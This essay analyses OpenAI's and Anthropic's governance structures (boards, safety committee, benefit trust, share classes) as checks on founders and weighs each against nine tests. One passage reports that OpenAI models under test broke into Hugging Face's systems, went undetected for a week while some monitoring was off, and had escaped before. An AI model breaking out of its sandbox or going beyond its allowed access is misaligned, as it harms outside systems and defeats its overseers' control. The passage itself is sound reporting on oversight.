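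The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them and that this made it hard for them to do their job. For example, they learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, learned the news minutes before the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company collapse. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the directors appointed an interim chief executive from outside, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team.

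The next day, almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it, and so did Mira Murati, whom the directors had first chosen to stand in for Altman. On 22 November the directors took Altman back. All of them except D'Angelo agreed to leave the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to its meetings. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

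OpenAI's structure passed most of the nine tests. The founders had set it up years before, it put Altman's job at risk, he could not dismiss the directors, and their authority covered everything the company did. The directors were short of information, but the deciding test was whether people could leave and rebuild the company elsewhere. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could leave without having to start again from nothing, and this made all the directors' powers ineffective.

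Fried and Reiter think the directors erred. They argue that the directors nearly wiped out the investors and damaged their own cause, since Altman stayed while most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI, later started rival companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at stake would have let this happen.

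The directors' conduct gives this reading some support. They explained themselves poorly, surprised their largest investor and had no permanent successor ready, although Sutskever had been worried for a year. The later departures are weaker evidence, because Sutskever and Murati had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

The other reading is that the binding was too weak. OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed to fire Sam Altman, but their decision lasted less than a week. The staff could have made the same threat to quit even if the directors had been right, and many employees owned shares whose value depended on the result.

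Both readings can be true. Better-prepared directors might have won over some of the staff, but directors who must persuade nearly everyone with shares before they can act are not much of a restraint, however well they behave. In this crisis, the directors were dismissing a man they did not trust, not trying to stop a launch, so nobody knows whether the staff would have revolted over a two-month delay to a model that some of them feared.

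The new board soon created a milder option than dismissal. In May 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first four members (OpenAI, 2024). In September the board gave the committee authority to oversee how the company develops and releases models. By November 2025 Altman was no longer a member.

### Why the founders could not release themselves

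In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. It wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and SoftBank was waiting to invest. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer 80,000 Hours interviewed, compared the plan with the structure it would have replaced and the one OpenAI eventually adopted.

| | Before the change | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
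| Nonprofit's control | Its directors ran the company | None, as a minority stockholder | It appoints the company's directors |
| Mission against profit | Mission first on everything | A balance at best | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's money | Everything above the investors' caps | A stake of roughly 10–20% | A 26% stake and a right to more |

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 after hearing of OpenAI's plans. OpenAI changed those plans in May 2025 after prompting from her and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI told its employees that conversations with civic leaders and the two offices had led to the decision. But ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition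 for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions".

Two state officials could do what the directors could not because of charity law. In an ordinary company, founders and investors who agree can rewrite nearly any rule, because few other people have a right to object. OpenAI's nonprofit has no owners who could do this. Its 2020 certificate of incorporation describes its property as "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. The directors look after that property for the people the charity exists to help, in this case all of humanity, and the attorney general represents those people under Delaware law.

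The nonprofit's assets included control of the company. Not For Private Gain argued in its open letter that the directors would breach their duty to the public and exceed their legal powers if they gave up that control. No court ruled on this because OpenAI withdrew its plan to end the nonprofit's control. But OpenAI's leaders could not be sure of winning, and they wanted to settle the matter so they could raise money. The threat of mass resignation had defeated the directors, but it could not work against Jennings and Bonta because they did not depend on OpenAI's staff.

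This is the closest either company has come to Ulysses asking his crew to untie him and being refused. The founders chose a charity in 2015, and that choice hindered their successors on the board when they asked to be released from it nine years later. But the founders may not have wanted it as protection from themselves. Fried and Reiter regard OpenAI's guardians as a by-product of its start as a nonprofit, and think that only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose theirs deliberately.

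The officials also made concessions. As Whitmer describes the old arrangement, once OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit alone would have governed it and Microsoft's licence would have ended. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights run until 2032. Whitmer calls this a "poignant loss" for the public.

Jennings and Bonta had the most influence before they agreed to the restructuring, because afterwards they could no longer withhold approval. They therefore got the promises in writing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ends only if both sides consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. But California also had an economic interest in OpenAI's growth, which may have given Bonta some reason not to slow the company down. The memorandum's first promise is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and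 its preamble emphasizes the thousands of jobs and the billion dollars a year that the company brings there.

### The terms since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the new company's shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so its value would have to reach roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares.

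At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. A launch that raised the company's value by 1% would raise the value of the foundation's shares by $1.4 billion, or 34 times what it gave away, so its directors have a strong charitable reason to approve such a launch.

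Special Class N shares give the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. Other stockholders can also remove directors, but only if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation can then fill the empty seats with people it prefers, so Fried and Reiter think the right has little effect. If every share carries one vote and holdings have stayed about the same, the other stockholders cannot use the right without Microsoft, because they have only 64% of the votes not held by the foundation.

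The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new kinds of shares that vote for directors. But the foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, which would end the foundation's control. The foundation must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a serious cut in its Class N rights, and the notice period starts only when he has all the material facts. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to go to court but not an automatic veto.

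The overlap between the two boards makes that release more worrying. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. They have to keep the two jobs apart, and the memorandum requires them to take annual training in how to do so, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to give.

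On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' returns. This limits the reasons they may act on, but it is a weaker constraint than it seems, because a director could still sincerely argue that beating a less careful rival serves the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee can act more directly, by stopping a release even if the model's risks fall within the company's own thresholds. The committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives all the materials its directors receive. The committee's right of approval comes from a contract between the foundation and the company. OpenAI had neither published the contract nor explained what counts as a safety and security issue when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the arrangement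 in September.

OpenAI also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. Dismissal used to require a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness, reported by Shopifreaks (2026). With eight such directors, dismissal takes six votes, so three directors can block it. The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, when all three non-employee directors voted against him. The foundation could now get around the rule by replacing the company directors who voted to keep him, but most of those making that decision would be removing their colleagues or themselves.

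### A donor sues too late

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, tried to enforce the original terms himself. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the foundation up to $150 billion, and he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Piedmont Exedra reported that a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and an expert on nonprofits each suggested to the jury that OpenAI was neglecting its mission.

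On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises. It found that he had missed the deadline to sue because he had known about the conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, followed it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

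A deadline of this kind is a problem for any binding that people loosen gradually. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested in 2023. OpenAI answered that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. A donor who waits to see whether a small change leads to a large one may run out of time to object to either.

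OpenAI's lawyer also argued that Musk's gifts came with no conditions and so created no charitable trust for him to enforce. The public couldn't safely depend on Musk anyway, because he owned a competing AI company and would have benefited if OpenAI had collapsed. The attorneys general don't have that conflict of interest, and they can sue if OpenAI breaks its 2025 promises. Whitmer thinks that investors with at least 2% of the shares could also sue if the company put profit ahead of safety, but they have little reason to.

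### How the guardians have used their powers

After the restructuring was complete, a critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The best evidence against this is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had held up others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. OpenAI has not revealed which models these were or how long they were delayed. The company may have respected the committee's authority, or the committee may have requested only delays that did the business little harm.

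Power over releases also does little about dangers that arise before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still being tested. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible. It later acknowledged that some of its monitoring had not been running on those tests. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation.

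The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had any staff. The foundation seems able to fix this. Under the memorandum, the company must supply, free of charge, the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", so he may not think to ask for safety staff.

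In July 2026, the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both of OpenAI's boards while the company was considering a stock market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Both banks are OpenAI customers and are featured on its website.

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee but is only an observer on the company's board. The memorandum required a second director of this kind by late October, and the *Report Card* suggests that OpenAI also wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face attack.

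Whatever OpenAI's motive, Christiano is close to the strict guardian that Rogoff recommends. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track" to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He has one vote among the foundation's eleven directors.

### The nine tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
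|---|---|---|
| Set up early | Pass | The founders chose a charity in 2015, before they had a product or an investor |
| Limits founders' votes and jobs | Partial | Altman can lose his job, but three of eight outside directors can now save it |
| Founders can't undo it alone or quickly | Pass | OpenAI's leaders tried in 2024, and two attorneys general stood in the way |
| Founders don't choose, pay or dismiss guardians | Partial | Directors choose their successors, but three who dismissed Altman lost their seats when he returned |
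| Covers launches and fundraising | Mostly | The safety committee can stop a release, but has no general say over fundraising |
| Guardians have their own information | Partial | Kolter sees what the company's directors see, but the committee has no known staff to look further |
| Public terms and an outside enforcer | Mostly | The attorneys general can sue, but the contract behind the committee's veto is secret |
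| Nobody can rebuild the company elsewhere | Fail | Staff showed in 2023 that they could leave together, and the 2025 terms do not address this |
| Nobody with a release gains from giving in | Partial | The attorneys general gain little from a launch, but the foundation can give up control and profits from the company's growth |

A stock market listing could change several of these results. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contract and the foundation's power over directors would both survive a listing. If the listing required a new kind of voting share, the foundation would have to approve it in writing, and nine of the eleven people making that decision would also be directors of the company issuing the shares.

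## How Anthropic's structure measures up

OpenAI's guardians came with the charity its founders chose in 2015, whereas Anthropic's founders designed their own from scratch. They created a trust in 2023, let it take over most of the board in stages, and left stockholders a way to end its power. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the founders also took a majority of the votes on most matters outside the trust's control. Founders who feared their own judgement might well create such a trust, but it is harder to see why they would want those votes.

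### A majority that came late

Anthropic created the trust's Class T stock when it closed a fundraising round in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said it wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit properly at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond Anthropic. Morley and colleagues were more tentative, writing that the company saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

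Under the original schedule, the trustees would have chosen three of five directors from November 2024, but they used their power slowly. They first chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, and later Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. According to Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, Anthropic did not announce that the trust's directors formed a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined them. By then the board had seven seats. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust gained the right to fill four of them in February.

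The trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May. That left the trust with three of the six remaining directors, and his seat was still empty in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three during those months, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the matter.

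Nobody outside the company knows why the trustees left the seat empty. They may have struggled to find someone without conflicts of interest, which loops suspects were why Kreps left. They may also have expected no disagreement serious enough to need a fourth vote. If a guardian waits for trouble before filling a seat, the new director will know little about the company when their vote matters most.

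It is also unclear who the trust's directors were. Anthropic's announcement that Chris Liddell was joining the board in February 2026 didn't mention the trust. Loops concluded by elimination that the trustees must have chosen him, because ordinary stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Kingston first thought so too, but later decided Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors.

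Both versions fit the number of seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares, states on its cover that the trust's directors will be a majority but doesn't name them. If Kingston is right, the trust's majority in April depended on a founder who is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The trust is supposed to restrain the company's leaders, so a majority that depends on one of them would be only nominal.

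### How stockholders can end the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's terms. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but that route closed when the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A large majority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent, which is what Fried and Reiter call the kill switch.

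The required majority rose from 75% of the voting power to 85% in November 2024, according to an automated fact-check at Longterm Wiki. The fact-check also described an alternative route that depends partly on 75% of the founders' own voting stock. Because it was automated, its figures are only a guide to the rules. If they are right, stockholders who wanted to save the trust needed more than 25% of the votes at first and now need just over 15%.

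Such figures were hard to check because Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs the trust. Loops found nothing in the charter, as amended in September, that let other stockholders override the trustees, and concluded that the rule must be in the trust agreement. The charter also referred to a voting agreement, also unpublished, that the trust had apparently signed. Loops pointed out that this agreement might restrict which directors the trustees could choose.

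Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, had raised the same worry in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, arguing that a trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without real power even if its drafters didn't intend to. The terms were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic's public filing, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). For more than three years, researchers and lawmakers who wanted to rely on the trust couldn't check how strong it was. Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that a commitment outsiders can't check does little to change what they expect.

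The filing made the voting rights much clearer, but the size of the majority now needed to end the trust is less certain. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, without giving a percentage.

The founders' new share may have changed who can end the trust. Suppose that ending it still takes 85% and that the count covers all the votes stockholders can cast on general matters. The founders' share has 50.1% of those votes, so the other stockholders can't end the trust without the founders. The founders would also need another 34.9%, which is about 70% of the votes that ordinary shares carry.

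Under these assumptions, investors alone could no longer remove trustees merely for costing them money. But founders and investors could still remove them together, and they are most likely to agree when a launch is both exciting and profitable. The trust would therefore be weakest when the founders wanted to escape it.

Anthropic has also planned for a future without the trust's share. The aim in such cases, according to the filing quoted in KSL, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone uncommitted to the mission acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit.

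That is a weak substitute for a guardian, because only stockholders can sue directors who neglect the mission. The board seats would matter more. If the trust's share disappeared and the general vote filled all seven seats, the founders could elect the whole board. They would then stand to gain control of the board, as well as a faster launch, from the trust's end.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each and closed the sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. That private stock carries no vote on general matters, because Anthropic separates the right to a share of its profits from the right to run it.

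| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
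| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' Class F share carries more than half of that vote, so they can fill all three seats whatever the public wants. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect any result, "regardless of how they vote". Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' voting power.

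The founders can direct Class F's votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. For example, if three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, and Class A holders vote 60–40 in favour, the founders' votes also split 60–40, so the public decides the result. This protects the company from as many as three reckless founders, but not from a temptation that most of them share.

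Class F disappears once the number of founders in their jointly owned company, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. Until then, each remaining founder may gain power as others leave. If the rule counts only founders still in the company, two of the last three could cast 50.1% of the vote. After Class F ends, the trust keeps its four seats because its own share does not expire. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time, and the trust to run it only after enough of them have left.

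The listing also gave the founders the power to elect three directors. Before it, according to loops, ordinary stockholders elected two of them and investors with preferred shares elected one. The Class E shares now allow staff to sometimes overrule the trust.

Anthropic's trust elects four directors, one of whom the company calls the "designated" director. When the trustees choose that director, or want to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and let the employees decide. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes this rule. The trustees can elect or remove their other three directors without this procedure.

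Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchanges usually require such committees to consist of independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts a company that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of its board. The trust's power therefore let the company put a founder on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice.

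### Who wins if the trust and the founders disagree?

Suppose all seven seats are full and the founders want to launch a new model immediately. The trustees have read a worrying test result and want to wait two months. The founders' three directors vote to launch. If all four of the trust's directors vote to wait, the board stops the launch four to three. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them, because the general vote doesn't choose the trust's directors.

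Suppose the designated director thinks the test result is a false alarm. The launch goes ahead by four votes to three. The trustees could replace any of their other three directors, but those three already agree with them, so the trustees try to remove the designated director instead. They can't honestly allege misconduct over a disagreement about a test. The nominating committee refuses to approve the removal, and the question goes to the staff.

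| How the staff vote | What happens to the seat | The board |
|---|---|---|
| For the founders | The designated director stays | 4–3 for launching |
| For the trust, which has no replacement ready | It becomes empty | 3–3 |
| For the trust, and later for its replacement | A cautious director fills it | 4–3 for waiting |

A tie may not be enough for the trustees to stop the launch. If the tie-breaking rule that loops described still applies, Dario Amodei would break the tie in favour of it. Even if the rule no longer applies, the board has already approved the launch, so the trustees would need a majority to reverse that decision.

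The procedure also takes time. Delay protects the guardian in Persson and Tabellini's argument, but here it works against the trustees, because the founders already have their majority and the trustees are trying to change it. A staff vote that takes three weeks can't stop a launch planned for the following week. The trustees could avoid this only by choosing a designated director likely to agree with them, long before they know what the disagreement will be about.

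So the founders can't outvote a united group of trust-appointed directors alone. With the staff's support, they may be able to keep or win the fourth vote. This is one way to read Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The trustees can likewise get the director they want if the staff support them.

The staff could vote for or against a delay. Many have shares and would gain from a successful launch, but Axios found in November that many also doubted that Anthropic's strongest models were safe to release. The staff also know the models better than the trustees do. A secret ballot would let employees with doubts support a delay without having to defend it to colleagues. That was hardly possible at OpenAI in 2023, when staff were signing a public letter.

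A formal vote might therefore make the trust stronger in a crisis. OpenAI's directors learned only after dismissing Altman that the staff were against them. If Anthropic's employees had just voted for the trust's candidate, they would be less likely to threaten to leave when that candidate cast the deciding vote. But the employee vote also gives the founders a way to defeat the trust without a crisis, and the committee that decides whether to hold that vote includes a founder.

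The example assumes that the board gets to decide on the launch. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule requiring managers to leave such decisions to the board. Directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, but they first have to know that a launch is coming and insist on considering it. If nobody tells them in time, the trust's four seats give it no say in the launch. OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer power because it can halt a release directly.

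### A shield for the mission, or power taken back?

Anthropic's founders own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Without Class F, the founders' new supervoting stock, the other voting stockholders could together have elected three directors and outvoted the founders on a merger. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that giving the founders this stock was partly meant to "insulate them from outside shareholder pressure".

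This can protect the trust as well as the founders. Jesse Fried expects guardians to back off when investors strongly object to a plan, because investors could remove them. If investors need the founders' votes to remove trustees, trustees who have the founders' support can ignore a falling share price, and so can a cautious chief executive. By Zinner's account, the share sale added about $117 billion to Anthropic's funds after costs. The company has already agreed to pay $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, so it could delay a model, at least for a while, without raising more money.

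Suppliers could also put pressure on Anthropic through their contracts, and Class F offers no protection against that. Amazon and Google will own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the sale, according to the prospectus figures Zinner gives, and neither can vote those shares. But Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers set out when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. The chipmaker AMD, for instance, agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and has so far paid half. Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has ever used them to influence the company.

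The less flattering interpretation is that the founders took back power from the arrangement that was supposed to restrain them. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that in September the company asked shareholders to give the seven collective control over most corporate matters. Founders who fear temptation should give up power as the stakes rise, but these founders sought more of it after investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May.

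The founders could instead have given the 50.1% to the trust, or created a share that could only block a takeover or an attack on the trust. Either would have protected the mission from investors without letting the founders choose three directors. The founders might reply that a trust with both sets of votes would have had nobody to correct it, and that the events at OpenAI in 2023 made this a reasonable fear. That would explain why they wanted a check on the trustees, but not why they should be that check themselves, since the trustees may need to overrule them.

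Class F probably helps protect the mission from investors, but it is poor evidence that the founders wanted protection from themselves. The trust remains better evidence, because the founders left four of the seven board seats with the trustees even when they asked stockholders for a large increase in their own power. If all four directors in those seats agree, they can dismiss the chief executive.

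### Pledges to give away the money

Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $19.9 billion at the price in the public sale. That gift would leave each founder with about $4 billion.

This weakens the financial temptation without removing it. Suppose a risky launch would raise the share price by 10%. A founder with all 240 million shares would gain about $2 billion. A founder who had already given away 80% of them would gain about $400 million, which is still a great deal of money, though it would hardly change how they live.

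Until the founders hand over the shares, however, the pledge may replace one temptation with another. The same 10% rise adds about $1.6 billion to what each founder can give to good causes. Someone who would be ashamed to launch early to get richer might not be ashamed to do it to fund a malaria programme. The OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same problem.

The founders' pledges to give away their money don't reduce their votes. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over Class F. The pledges also do nothing about the wish to be first, or to build the technology that cures cancer. For people who are already very rich, those temptations may be stronger than money, and more dangerous.

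### The trustees

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic went public. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

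Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the company's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number. Federal Reserve governors have terms of up to 14 years, which make it easier to take unpopular decisions. One-year terms offer less of this protection, but the weakness is limited because a strict trustee needs the other trustees' support for renewal, not the founders'.

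The founders had more influence at the beginning. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that they were involved in selecting the original trustees, and that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Only Shah remains of those five, and he still chairs the trust. But a founder's influence can outlast the trustees he picked if they choose successors who think as they do.

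The filing calls for "financially disinterested" trustees. This rules out a stake in Anthropic as one of the secret rewards that Obstfeld and Rogoff warned about, but it does not rule out a job at the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer.

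There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee, and he may make the company more careful from the inside. But his move shows other trustees that they could get a senior job at Anthropic if its managers think well of them. A rule barring trustees from working for the company for two or three years after they leave would remove this incentive to please managers, with little downside.

Kingston noticed another gap in the summer of 2026, when the trustees knew a lot about foreign policy and the economy but seemed to have less expertise in how people might lose control of advanced AI. Stein-Perlman had already worried that two AI safety experts might have left the trust without similar people replacing them. Stubbs uses AI in his research and has written about its reliability, but his field is astrophysics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather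 than AI safety, even though the filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have.

Trustees don't need to be engineers to be strict. Rogoff suggested judging a guardian by their past statements, and Kingston mentions that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The endorsement doesn't commit him to the book's conclusions, but it suggests that he takes the danger seriously. An ambiguous test result would be a harder problem, because a trustee who can't judge it will have to ask someone who can, and most of the people who know the model well work for Anthropic.

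Loops found that Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a sale of most of its shares. Loops's examples do not include ordinary product launches. Kahn writes that the trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, so they may hear about many launches informally. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic agreed to admit in September could be a second source of information if they report to the trustees as well as to managers.

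The board has its own safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell in October. Liddell was Microsoft's chief financial officer and later worked in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan's experience running a drug company is relevant, because he has had to decide whether a profitable product is safe enough to sell. But drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug, whereas the committee may have to judge a model for which no regulator sets the standard.

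The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. When the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the trustees made no reported public objection. They may have agreed with the change, or argued against it in private and lost. They may also have stopped other plans without outsiders knowing. OpenAI's safety committee had asked for two delays, but the public learned this only because its chair had to testify in court, which Anthropic's trustees have not yet had to do.

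The trustees' silence could mean that they are powerful enough to get their way quietly, or that they never object. Anthropic could let outsiders tell the difference by publishing, after a year or so, how often the trustees had asked for a delay and whether they got it. This would reveal little to competitors and give the trustees a record to point to, as central bankers have.

### The nine tests

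| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set up early | Mostly | The trust dates from 2023, but the founders changed the balance of power in 2026, when the company was worth about $1 trillion or more |
| Limits founders' votes and jobs | Partial | The trust's four directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the founders gained control of three seats and most general votes |
| Founders can't undo it alone or quickly | Mostly | They need other stockholders to end the trust, or the staff to win the designated seat |
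| Founders don't choose, pay or dismiss guardians | Mostly | Trustees choose their successors, but the founders helped to select the first ones and the company has hired one |
| Covers launches and fundraising | Partial | The trust acts mainly through directors, and no known rule sends every important launch to them |
| Guardians have their own information | Partial | Trustees get notice of some major actions but rely on the company to explain its models |
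| Public terms and an outside enforcer | Mostly fail | The share classes are now public, but Anthropic kept the trust's terms private for years and named no outside enforcer |
| Nobody can rebuild the company elsewhere | Fail | Staff could leave together, and Amazon and Google have the computers to receive them |
| Nobody with a release gains from giving in | Fail | Investors gain from a lucrative launch, and founders would gain from the trust's end |

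Some of these results depend on how many founders stay. Once fewer than three remain and Class F disappears, the stockholders will be scattered and will elect only a minority of the board, and no founder will be able to block or lead an attempt to remove the trust. The structure will therefore be strongest after almost everyone who asked to be bound by it has left.
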